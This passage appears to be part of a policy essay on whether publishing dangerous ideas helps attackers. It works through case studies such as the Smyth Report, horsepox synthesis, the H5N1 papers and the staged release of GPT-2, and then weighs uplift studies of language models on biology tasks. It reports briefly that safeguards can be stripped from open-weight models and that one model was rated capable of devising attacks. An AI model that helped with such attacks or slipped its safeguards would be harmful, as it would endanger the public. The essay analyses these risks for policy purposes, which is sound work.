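Even a promise not to use a weapon can serve as an endorsement of it. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

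### The Smyth Report

Experts who have already carried out an idea can say much more about it than that it worries them. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government published the physicist Henry Smyth's history of the project that had built the bombs. The government wanted to inform the public and to signal what could and could not be said about the new weapon.

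Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, objected that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Officials judged that it revealed nothing vital. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that they had decided what to release by asking what they could hope to keep secret, and they did not think they could hide basic science or the main facts about such large industrial projects.

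Boyd quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who studied how the Soviet Union used the report and concluded that it was "perhaps the most important single source of American information" for the Soviet bomb project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies. Gordin argues that without the report, the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook. Boyd also cites Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme, who recalled using the same material decades later.

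Szilard and the officials could both have been right about the report. The explosions had already proved that a bomb was possible, but they didn't show how the Americans had made one or which lines of work they had thought worth the expense. A censor who checked the report sentence by sentence might find no secret in it. Like the expert's shortlist, it was useful to a rival largely because of what it selected.

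Von Hippel thinks the report helped less than this suggests. Other countries found it useful for teaching, he says, but had to fill in the details themselves, and two spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. These facts are compatible with Gordin's finding, because a public report can be handed to thousands of scientists and engineers, while only a few people are allowed to see a stolen design. It is much harder to say how much time the report saved. The Soviet Union was already committed to building a bomb and would very probably have built one without it.

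### The horsepox synthesis

In 2017 it emerged that scientists in Canada had built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to the virus that causes smallpox, which has been eradicated and officially exists in only two secure collections. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history of the safeguards on DNA orders, people considered it infeasible to synthesise viruses of this family before the Canadian work.

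Noyce and Evans (2018), who did the experiments, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that their result "shows that no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". They agreed that any method for making horsepox could in principle make smallpox. But they denied that they had given anyone the means, arguing that plenty of talented scientists can extract the same knowledge from earlier papers. They added that the work remains difficult and takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have.

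This is a version of the argument that attackers would have the information anyway. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the paper supplied missing instructions, but a weaker answer to the reply from endorsement. A scientist who could have worked out the method from earlier papers might still have doubted that it would work, and after 2017 he had much less reason to.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, wrote that the possibility was "hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology", because researchers had already assembled far larger genomes. He argued that most people would never have made the connection if news coverage had not made it for them. On this account, specialists learned little, but outsiders learned that the synthesis was possible and that experts found it alarming. This is hard to reconcile fully with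 the report that people had thought the synthesis infeasible. Perhaps many specialists expected it to become possible without knowing whether anyone could yet do it.

A demonstration also convinces defenders. Advisers to the World Health Organization had discussed the risk from synthetic smallpox in 2015, but it was after the horsepox work that the US government and the companies that make DNA began to consider how to strengthen the screening of orders. Officials, like attackers, may not act on a possibility until somebody has shown that it is real.

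Esvelt thinks the team could have kept most of the scientific benefit with less danger. It could have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without saying where the virus came from, or assembled a virus of similar size that had no especially deadly relative. The second choice would still have proved the technique while giving reporters less reason to write about smallpox.

### Naming a pandemic agent

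Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has also argued against publicly identifying viruses that could cause a new pandemic. Some scientists want to collect viruses from wild animals and find out which could spread between people, so that vaccines can be ready in advance. Esvelt objects that this would solve an attacker's hardest problem, which is telling the few viruses that could start a pandemic from the many that animals carry. As the tools of biology become cheaper, more people can make a virus whose genome is public. If a respected laboratory announces that a particular virus is a credible pandemic agent, all of those people know which one to choose. A new virus could also spread around the world before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

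This is like the example of the fifty ideas, except that the list is far longer and the attacker can't easily test the ideas on it. The general idea of starting a pandemic is obvious, and Esvelt's argument doesn't assume that the attacker lacks it.

Esvelt's 2018 article reflects the same concern. He writes that certain published genomes are dangerous but gives no references, because each citation of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find. He also proposes that companies screen DNA orders against a private database, to which experts would add entries without seeing each other's. Defenders need such a list, but an attacker who stole it would have a very good shortlist.

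Esvelt doesn't favour secrecy for its own sake. He and his colleagues openly described gene drive, a way of spreading engineered changes through wild populations, after experts from several fields agreed that it would be hard to misuse. A gene drive spreads slowly, anyone can detect it by sequencing, and a later one can overwrite it. A pandemic virus favours attackers much more than a gene drive does.

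His own warnings are open to the objection he makes to others. When a prominent biologist writes that an engineered pandemic could "grievously harm civilization", he lends his authority to the idea that a whole class of weapon could work. He tries to limit the effect by not naming specific members of the class. That seems a reasonable compromise if, as he assumes, attackers already know about the class but have trouble choosing within it.

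Some critics believe defenders would lose too much. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, an interview with the former head of the US infectious disease institute, the interviewer takes Esvelt to be saying that nobody should experiment on likely pandemic viruses, and doubts that scientists can understand a new virus, even one from a familiar family, without having studied it in animals. A vaccine designed from its relatives might fail or cause harm. This is a serious objection to banning the experiments. It is a weaker objection to keeping the results confidential, although that would be difficult in a field where many laboratories need them.

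Others defend the search for viruses on grounds of cost. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* examines the Global Virome Project, which sought $1.2 billion over ten years to find unknown viruses. The review compares this cost with the far larger economic losses from COVID-19. The comparison supports the project if its findings would prevent a pandemic and wouldn't make a deliberate one more likely. Esvelt's argument is about the second condition, which the comparison doesn't address.

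Noyce and Evans think it is futile to oppose technological advances and want governments to regulate the products instead, as laws in Canada and other countries already do by forbidding people to possess the smallpox virus. But they concede that synthetic biology compromises the policy of locking up existing stocks. Once people can make a virus from information, a law against possessing it may deter a university laboratory without stopping a determined attacker.

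### How good is the shortlist?

Several replies accept that a good shortlist would help an attacker but deny that experts' public statements amount to one.

Experts are fallible. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin recounts how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In the 2013 case of the apparently new toxin, other laboratories examined the bacteria and contradicted the claims that the toxin was so different and that existing treatments did not work against it. An attacker who had acted on the first alarm would have chosen a toxin whose effects doctors could treat. Al-Qaeda may have made a similar mistake when it believed warnings that biological weapons were easy to make.

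There is good evidence that experts err, and al-Qaeda's programme is some evidence that their errors can waste an attacker's effort. But this falls well short of showing that expert warnings are useless to attackers. In the example, the attacker would do better to ignore the experts only if they left the working idea off the shortlist more than nine times in ten. A wrong forecast of when a rival will succeed is also weak evidence of how well experts can judge whether a method would work.

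Officials could in principle mislead attackers by sounding alarmed about methods they know would fail. But this would also mislead the public and many defenders, and anyone who discovered the deception would have reason to doubt the next genuine warning.

The reply that official threat lists already exist is easy to verify. Lewis and colleagues mention two that include the toxin from the 2013 case, an American register of regulated agents and an international export-control list. If an attacker can read such a list, another article saying that a listed agent is dangerous probably tells him little. But the reply doesn't cover ideas missing from the lists, and Lewis and colleagues think it is easy to imagine hazardous work that the official categories would miss. It also doesn't cover an expert who ranks the items on a list. If the attacker's fifty ideas have already been narrowed to five,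 and someone correctly identifies the best one, the attacker's chance of success rises again, from 40% to 100%.

Another reply is that the public discussion contains so many bad ideas that nobody could find the good ones. Boyd describes how inventing plots became a "fiendish hobby" for analysts after the attacks of September 2001, and the security expert Bruce Schneier has run a regular contest for the most dramatic plot. In the example, if experts endorsed 25 ideas instead of five, the attacker's chance would fall from 40% to 8%, still double the 4% he started with. If they endorsed all fifty, it would return to 4%. If they also persuaded him to take fifty more useless ideas just as seriously, it would fall to 2%.

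Dilution could be a real benefit of careless talk, but nobody seems to have measured it. Boyd concedes that analysts have identified weaknesses in countless targets since 2001 and that terrorists have not exploited them. Dilution might explain that, but terrorists may also have lacked the interest or skill, or never read the articles. Attackers can also take some sources more seriously than others, so entries in a plot contest do little to hide a laboratory's published result. If readers comment on the entries and pick the best, they undo the dilution by producing a shortlist. Elliot Panek, whom Boyd quotes, worried that a large and educated readership would be better at this than any group of terrorists, and would be "doing the terrorists' work for them".

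### What silence gives away

An attacker can also learn from silence. During the Second World War, American physicists stopped publishing their results on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library and noticed that they no longer carried papers on fission, or anything by the scientists who used to write them. He correctly inferred that these scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project.

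Flerov noticed the silence because it followed several years of frequent publication in a field he knew well. Silence about an idea nobody has discussed would not stand out in this way. He also learned much less from the missing papers than readers learned from the Smyth Report three years later. He learned that the Americans took fission seriously, but not what they were doing about it.

Suppression reveals more when it comes late, because people can see exactly what somebody wants to hide. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release a finding publicises it, shows bad actors which approaches experts fear, and rewards anyone seeking notoriety. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* asked the US Department of Energy to check an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government went to court to stop publication. According to Boyd, the retired government physicist Hugh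 DeWitt believed that if the department had answered "no comment", as it usually did, readers would have paid the article little attention. Instead, the case inspired someone else to publish similar information, and the government gave up.

In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, a former intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan. Dozens of advance copies were already in circulation, so anyone who had one could compare it with the censored edition and find the sensitive passages. The censored edition topped Amazon's bestseller list.

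Something similar had happened to the Smyth Report. The first version contained a sentence about a technical difficulty, but the next American edition omitted that sentence. The Russian translation mainly followed the later edition yet included the missing sentence word for word, so somebody in the Soviet Union had evidently compared the two.

So there is good evidence that late suppression attracts attention, and in the Soviet case it attracted the adversary's. None of these cases shows that suppression helped anyone build a weapon. They are also a biased sample, because when officials quietly persuade an author to leave something out and nobody notices, the case goes unreported.

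## How has the argument fared in real decisions to publish?

Editors, officials and researchers have often had to decide whether to release something an attacker might use, and somebody has usually said it was already available. For the best-documented cases, we can check what that claim covered, who disputed it, what people decided and, as far as anyone knows, what happened afterwards. Most of these cases come from biology, where scientists routinely publish their results and a few kinds of misuse could kill a great many people.

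### The paper on the milk supply

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack that contaminated the American milk supply with a toxin. They estimated that one attack could expose hundreds of thousands of people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked the journal to hold it. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and said it gave too much detail about weak points in the supply chain.

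His objection came late. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the work the previous autumn with the dairy industry and with officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security. A health department official then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem.

After about a month of talks, the journal published the paper without substantive changes, as Check reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005). In his editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), Alberts claimed that the sensitive information was already online and argued that publication would make the country safer. During the talks, the Academy had learned that milk processing had improved since 2001, so the danger was probably smaller than the paper estimated. But many of the government's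 protective guidelines were voluntary, and Alberts hoped that an informed public would press companies to follow them. The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

There is good evidence that the general idea was old. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the dairy industry's trade association calls the scenario "neither novel nor new". Government scientists had studied it in the 1950s, when they were worried about communists, and the Food and Drug Administration had raised it with the industry in 2002. At least one violent organisation had also thought of something similar. A commentary on a Stanford website describes an Irish Republican Army plot, never carried out, to infect British soldiers through their milk.

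Detlefsen opposed publication anyway. He complained that these debates always seem to end with someone saying that terrorists know it all already, which he thought overlooked "misguided or mentally ill citizens" who copy what they hear about. He also had a commercial reason to object, since frightened customers might stop buying milk. But his point about imitators is fair, and it is much the same as the distinction between a few sophisticated attackers and many unsophisticated ones. His evidence is weaker. He cites carjackings and school shootings, where people imitated real crimes that required little more than a weapon, while anyone imitating Wein and Liu's scenario would first have to obtain the toxin.

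Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, argued in the same volume that this would be much harder than Wein and Liu assumed. If he is right, the paper was less useful to an attacker than Simonson feared, and less reliable as a warning.

The two sides were therefore arguing about different things. Alberts was right that the idea was not new, and he could document his claim about the details. But the paper also added an estimate, by Stanford researchers in a leading journal, that the attack could work on an enormous scale, and neither of his points covers that. The dispute then brought the estimate to a much larger audience. Detlefsen says the story appeared in more than 500 newspapers.

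As far as anyone knows, nobody has attempted the attack. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) reviewed incidents from 1946 to mid-2015 and found that access to dangerous agents was the key to most of the attacks carried out. This suggests that potential attackers lacked materials more than ideas. The improvements that Alberts mentioned came before the paper describing the attack was published, and it is unclear whether publication led to any more.

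### Mousepox

The 2001 mousepox paper came out of an Australian project to make a virus that would sterilise pest mice. The altered virus killed them instead, including many that had been vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that somebody could make a smallpox virus that vaccines would not stop.

The researchers and the journal's editors understood this danger and published anyway. According to Boyd, they reasoned that the crucial elements of the work had already appeared elsewhere. An expert panel of the US National Academies later agreed, finding little technical information in the paper "that was not already abundantly available in the literature".

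Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001), who worked at the same institution as the original team, made the stronger claim in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* that a specialist could have foreseen the result itself. Lewis and colleagues report that the pair concluded nobody should have attempted the experiment.

So the editors and these critics both thought the work revealed little new, but the editors took this as a reason to publish it and the critics as a reason not to have done the experiment. The critics' inference is at least as good. If specialists could predict the result, the experiment mainly proved them right. An attacker who had doubted the prediction would value that proof, as with the horsepox synthesis.

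It is hard to tell whether the result was predictable. Müllbacher and Lobigs wrote after it had become famous, when hindsight bias would have made it look more foreseeable, and the specialists who did the experiment had expected a different result. A written prediction from before the experiment would settle the question. Other people may also have come across similar results. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Nobody seems to have confirmed these stories, but if they are true, the published record understates how often people make such discoveries.

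Other critics thought information about how to alter smallpox could only endanger society. The Australian government thought publication was safer, because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what the change could do. This reason concerns accidents rather than attacks, so it is not part of the seven-step argument. The government's reason is strongest when a discovery is easy to make by chance, so here the claim that others would find it anyway directly supports a warning.

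Ian Ramshaw, one of the researchers, later said that the research "should never have started in the first place". Boyd quotes the remark from *The mousepox experience* (2009), an interview with two of the team. In the same interview Ramshaw said that anything scientifically interesting should be published, and Boyd cannot see how the two remarks fit together. They are consistent if Ramshaw thought that producing the result was a mistake but that, once it existed, other scientists needed to know about it.

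Nobody is known to have misused the work. It led to the National Academies study, and some experts credit it with prompting the development of smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a sceptical review of fears about engineered pathogens, describes it as the most widely cited example of research that could be put to harmful use. People who cite the paper as a warning have probably brought it far more readers than the journal did.

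### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a form that could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by another method. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

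In this case, the argument was mostly that nature might produce such a virus without anyone's help. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already occurred in wild strains, though not together in any one of them, so wild strains might already have been evolving to spread between people. Supporters of publication said health workers needed to know which mutations to look for.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, was not convinced, and in December 2011 its members voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they would have allowed publication only if the information needed to repeat the experiments was removed. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records the chair's explanation that the board did not want to keep the details from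 people with a legitimate need for them.

By then the board could keep only the data secret, because Fouchier had already announced the result and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An attacker who followed the news knew that the experiment had worked and that Fouchier was alarmed by the result.

Even the data proved difficult to withhold. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy required research to be either open or classified, and that it was impractical to classify work done in ordinary university laboratories. No system existed for giving the full papers to some scientists and not others. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions, which made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to laboratory animals than early reports had suggested. Its members now unanimously supported publishing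 Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within a few months.

The board's change of mind therefore shouldn't be counted as a success for the argument that attackers would have had the information anyway. The board changed its mind partly because the virus looked less dangerous and the research more useful, and partly because the alternative to full publication was hardly workable. Later cases shouldn't be counted as successes for the argument either. Editors have nearly always published papers like these in full, often with an editorial about their scientific value.

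Flu researchers stopped this kind of work for about a year, and the US government began to examine such proposals before paying for them. Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe that the debate has since moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. If accidents are the main worry, how many laboratories repeat the work after reading about it matters much more than what attackers would have thought of.

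### The toxin whose sequence stayed secret

The researchers who reported botulinum toxin H, an apparently new toxin, in 2013 made the opposite choice. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence, which was not already available and might have given an attacker an easier route to the toxin. The journal agreed because no treatment existed yet.

Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution if existing treatments really failed, but it also made that claim harder to check. Lewis and colleagues point out that few other groups could work on a treatment or assess the danger without the sequence. The alarm proved false once other laboratories received samples of the bacteria. A commentary on their findings argued that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Nobody has shown that the original team had such motives, but a rule that lets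 discoverers decide who may check their work would protect people who did.

The case is often cited in favour of openness, and it shows that secrecy can keep a false alarm going. But the correction came from giving samples to a few competent laboratories and did not depend on giving everybody the sequence, so targeted disclosure from the start might have worked just as quickly.

### Asking the public for plots

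Bruce Schneier began his plot contests in April 2006, when he asked readers of his blog to invent attacks that were "horrific and completely ridiculous, but plausible". His purpose was satirical. He thought that governments wasted money on defences against particular dramatic plots, since attackers could choose a different one. On this view, plots are so easy to invent that another few hundred make no difference. No attack is known to have come from the contests.

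In August 2007, the economist Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, asked readers in earnest how they would attack if they were terrorists. He was writing on a blog that the *New York Times* had just begun to host. His own suggestion was based on the 2002 sniper shootings around Washington. He thought sending in ideas was a public service because he assumed that many more opponents of terrorism than terrorists would read the post.

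Many readers were furious. Levitt replied the next day that anyone who thought terrorists hadn't considered something similar after seeing the news from Washington in 2002 must take them for idiots. He added that terrorists had an almost endless supply of simple methods, and that since six years had passed without another major attack in the United States, they were probably either incompetent or not really trying to spread terror.

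The first part of this reply is a good defence of Levitt's own example, which had been on the news for weeks, but not of his invitation to a huge audience to send in ideas. He could not have known whether ideas he hadn't seen were obvious. On the day of the original post, Elliot Panek worried that a large readership might out-invent terrorists. If readers are as inventive as Panek thought, they would help defenders more than Levitt's critics allowed, but they might also produce something that no terrorist had considered.

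The US Army also wanted inventive people to imagine attacks, but it kept the results secret. After September 2001, an institute it funded brought together Hollywood screenwriters and directors to suggest scenarios. An official explained the secrecy: "Our worst nightmare was that we would suggest scenarios to terrorists." The organisers evidently did not believe that terrorists would already have thought of everything a screenwriter could.

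Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the sessions helped anyone. But officials could compare a sealed list of this kind with every plot that came to light over the following twenty years, to see how many of the screenwriters' ideas attackers had come up with on their own. This would avoid selecting ideas after an attack has made them famous. No such comparison seems to be public.

The closest case to such a test is from 1994, when officials reportedly cut a passage in which Marvin Cetron predicted an aircraft attack. In December of that year, Algerian terrorists hijacked an Air France airliner, reportedly intending to blow it up over Paris or fly it into the Eiffel Tower. In a Tom Clancy novel from the mid-1990s, an airliner is flown into the US Capitol. So cutting the passage did not keep the idea out of circulation, and at least one violent group seems to have had it within months.

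This supports Cetron better than the attacks of 2001 alone, because it suggests that a second group had a similar idea, but it is still only one idea. We also don't know what harm, if any, the cut did. Officials might have ignored the passage if they had read it, as others ignored the predictions that were published.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI described how the program worked but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It then released larger versions in stages over the year.

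Critics of OpenAI's delay said that malicious people could easily build similar programs themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe report that a University of Washington team used this argument to justify publishing a program it had designed to write fake news, which it hoped would help others learn to detect fake news. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay because he said such programs were not dangerous. When he later released one himself, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Either position could be right, but together they oppose delay whether or not the programs are dangerous.

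In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the full program, built with about $50,000 worth of donated computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, and that withholding the original was therefore futile.

The students did show that skilled people could rebuild GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement. But they worked from OpenAI's published description and already knew that the method worked, so their result is little evidence of how soon anyone would have had the idea without that information. It also doesn't show that a malicious group would have made the effort to rebuild the model, and no such group needed to after the students released their version.

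Another student, Connor Leahy, had announced a similar project in June but decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI and others. His choice shows that someone can make the same discovery independently and still not publish it. Anyone who says "somebody else would have released it" is therefore predicting both that another person would make the discovery and that they would choose to publish it.

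Gokaslan compared OpenAI's delay unfavourably with the month or so that software researchers often wait before publishing a flaw. Those researchers wait so that the software's maker can fix the flaw. Fake text had no equivalent fix, so it is harder to say how long OpenAI should have waited or what the delay was for. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Far more capable programs have since become freely available, and people have used some of them for fraud and propaganda. It would be practically impossible to work out how much of that, if any, depended on GPT-2's release.

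### What a lack of attacks can show

Defenders of publication can point out that none of these papers or contests is known to have led to an attack. Boyd concedes the general pattern, and noted in 2011 that nobody had copied the Washington snipers in eight years. He still thinks people should judge the danger in advance instead of relying on recent experience, because one spectacular attack could break that pattern.

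A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophic attack has a 1% chance of happening over twenty years, and publishing a paper either has no effect or raises that chance to 3%. Twenty years without an attack are then 99% likely if the paper was harmless and 97% likely if it was dangerous. After twenty years without an attack, someone who began by thinking these equally probable should lower the chance that the paper was dangerous only from 50% to 49.5%. Yet if the attack would kill 100,000 people, raising its chance from 1% to 3% adds 2,000 expected deaths.

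Additional cases change the estimate only slowly. If ten such papers were either all harmless or all dangerous, and no attack followed any of them, the estimated chance that they were dangerous would fall to about 45%. It would take more than 140 papers to bring it down to 5%. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar for any attack that is very unlikely with or without publication. For common crimes, a few years without an incident would be much better evidence. Some disclosures are too recent to provide even that. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists deliberately published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life.

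The records are also incomplete. An attack may fail so badly that nobody notices, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did, and attackers rarely say what they have read. An exception came in 2010, when an al-Qaeda affiliate described its attempt to blow up two cargo aircraft and referred to a public report by American government auditors on cargo inspection. The group knew of the report but may not have needed it.

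The clearest example of harm took decades to become known. In 1975 the *Sunday Times* revealed that the British patent office had allowed the formula for a nerve agent to be published. Several countries had declassified the formula years earlier, so the newspaper could fairly have said that the information was already available. But a British patent agent thought that an amateur could not have found the right document without the article. Boyd cites the weapons analyst Geoffrey Forden, who wrote in 2007 that the article had been the catalyst for Iraq's nerve gas programme. If Forden is right, someone who looked for consequences in 1980 and found none would have wrongly concluded that the article had done no harm.

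Supporters of secrecy can't treat years without an attack as evidence for their view either. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people, and officials who feared imitators asked the *Journal of the American Medical Association* not to describe the method. The editors withheld the description for twelve years. If nobody copied the attack in that time, withholding it may have prevented an imitation, or nobody may have wanted to try.

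## Do AI models change what attackers would find anyway?

Attackers can now get ideas from large language models as well as from their own thinking, reading and conversations. If a model would readily suggest an idea to anyone who asked, an article describing that idea adds less danger than it once did. But models may also help people carry out ideas they already have, which would make it more dangerous to give anyone the idea.

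### When a model supplies the idea

A model raises counterfactual availability only if the attacker asks it for ideas, it answers with the idea in question instead of refusing, and he recognises the suggestion as a good one. Let $m$ be the probability that all of this happens for an attacker who would otherwise lack the idea. His chance of coming to hold the idea then rises from $p$ to

$$p + (1-p)\,m$$

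In the earlier invented example, the organised groups had a 30% chance of having the idea if the speaker kept quiet and a 60% chance if he disclosed it. Suppose half of them would ask a model, the model would name the idea half the time, and 40% of those who saw it would recognise its value. Then $m$ is 0.1. The two chances become 37% and 64%, so disclosure adds 27 percentage points instead of 30. If $m$ were 0.8, disclosure would add only 6. Disclosure would add even less if the people who read articles about attacks were also the most likely to ask a model.

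A group that is satisfied with bombs is unlikely to ask a model for anything else. But asking takes little effort, so models may matter most to people who are unhappy with their plans and would never do lengthy research.

Whether a model answers depends partly on its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that safeguards have improved but remain imperfect, and that people can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even a model that answers may not produce the idea. Its suggestions probably favour ideas that are common in its training text, which would mainly make ideas that many people already had easier to find. According to the same report, AI "co-scientists", systems that assist researchers, have rediscovered unpublished scientific findings, so models can sometimes go beyond what is in print. An attacker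 who can't describe his problem as precisely as a scientist may get much less from them.

Recognising a good suggestion may be the hardest part for an attacker. Suppose only one of 1,000 methods would work, and he thinks of 20 and tries one at random. There is a 2% chance that the working method is on his list and, if it is, a 1 in 20 chance that he picks it, so his overall chance is 0.1%. If a model lengthens his list to 200, those chances become 20% and 1 in 200, and his overall chance is still 0.1%. The longer list helps him only if he can judge which methods are more likely to work.

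A longer list of ideas does make an attacker better able to use a hint. Suppose an expert's vague remark would let a reader pick out the right method if it were already on his list, but would not give him the idea otherwise. That remark would help an attacker with 20 ideas 2% of the time and an attacker with 200 ideas 20% of the time. So models could make it more dangerous to endorse an idea, even while making it safer to mention one. If a model could also rank the list accurately, the expert's opinion would add less.

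Models may also change $s$, the chance that an attacker who has the idea carries it through. If they multiply $s$ by $k$, they multiply the danger that a disclosure adds by $k(1-m)$. For example, if models double $s$, disclosure adds more danger than before unless models would also have given the idea to at least half of the attackers who lacked it.

### What uplift studies have measured

Researchers have studied "uplift," which is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a task compared with a stated baseline, such as having only an internet connection.

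*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five harmless tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

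Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These models most likely gave novices modest help.

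Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish the central tasks without models and 27% with models. They overestimated both what novices could do and how much models would help. A speaker who assumes that any attacker with a chatbot could carry out an idea may be making the same mistake.

Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the three central tasks together. If we use this as a rough value of $k$, models make disclosure more dangerous unless they would have supplied the idea to at least 24% of the attackers who lacked it. At the upper end of the estimate, 2.35, that threshold is 57%. At the lower end, models slightly reduce success, so there is no added danger to offset. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attacker's $k$ could be quite different.

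In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. They compared how 57 novices performed with and without models on questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, rising from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts without them, although the experts had at most 30 minutes a question.

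Participants often judged the models' answers poorly. Most tried to check them, yet the models alone frequently scored higher than people using models. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the people with models scored 25%. When these participants said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. This suggests that an attacker could receive a good idea and discard it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and an attacker might too, but he would then also follow the model's bad suggestions.

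In one task, both groups received the research paper describing the method they needed, and people with models did no better (53%) than people without (58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that models had mainly helped participants find the right source. If so, a publication and a model can partly substitute for each other. The task is weak evidence, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

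Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. That is worrying, but some may have met refusals without mentioning them. They were also asking for help with set problems, so the figure is a poor guide to how models would respond to someone who asked for ways to attack people.

In both studies the researchers supplied the goal, so the results show how well people pursued it, not whether they would have thought of it themselves. The blind test of obviousness described earlier could measure that if half the participants used a model. The difference between the two halves in how many people produced the idea would be a direct estimate of how much models raise counterfactual availability.

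Some developers' tests come closer to measuring invention. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute" novel attack strategies when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and in September it classed Astra as Critical. The classification doesn't show whether Astra produces strategies that human attackers would have missed, because a model can qualify through the first ability alone, and the second combines invention with execution.

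The evidence is so thin partly because of information hazards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead. Governments classify some of the relevant data, and some evaluators withhold their results. Idea generation is probably even harder to study in public. Researchers can publish how many people succeeded in growing cells without that figure helping an attacker, but a model's list of promising new attacks would itself be an idea hazard.

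Zhang and colleagues published totals without operational detail, but they acknowledge that their paper is still a potential attention hazard because it shows that models can substitute for expertise. They argue that concealment would hold back the development of safeguards.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on what people compare it with. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success, and companies release any model that raises this chance by less than a tenth over what is already available. After ten releases that each raise it by 9%, the chance is about 2.4%, more than double where it started, even though each company can truthfully describe its own step as small.

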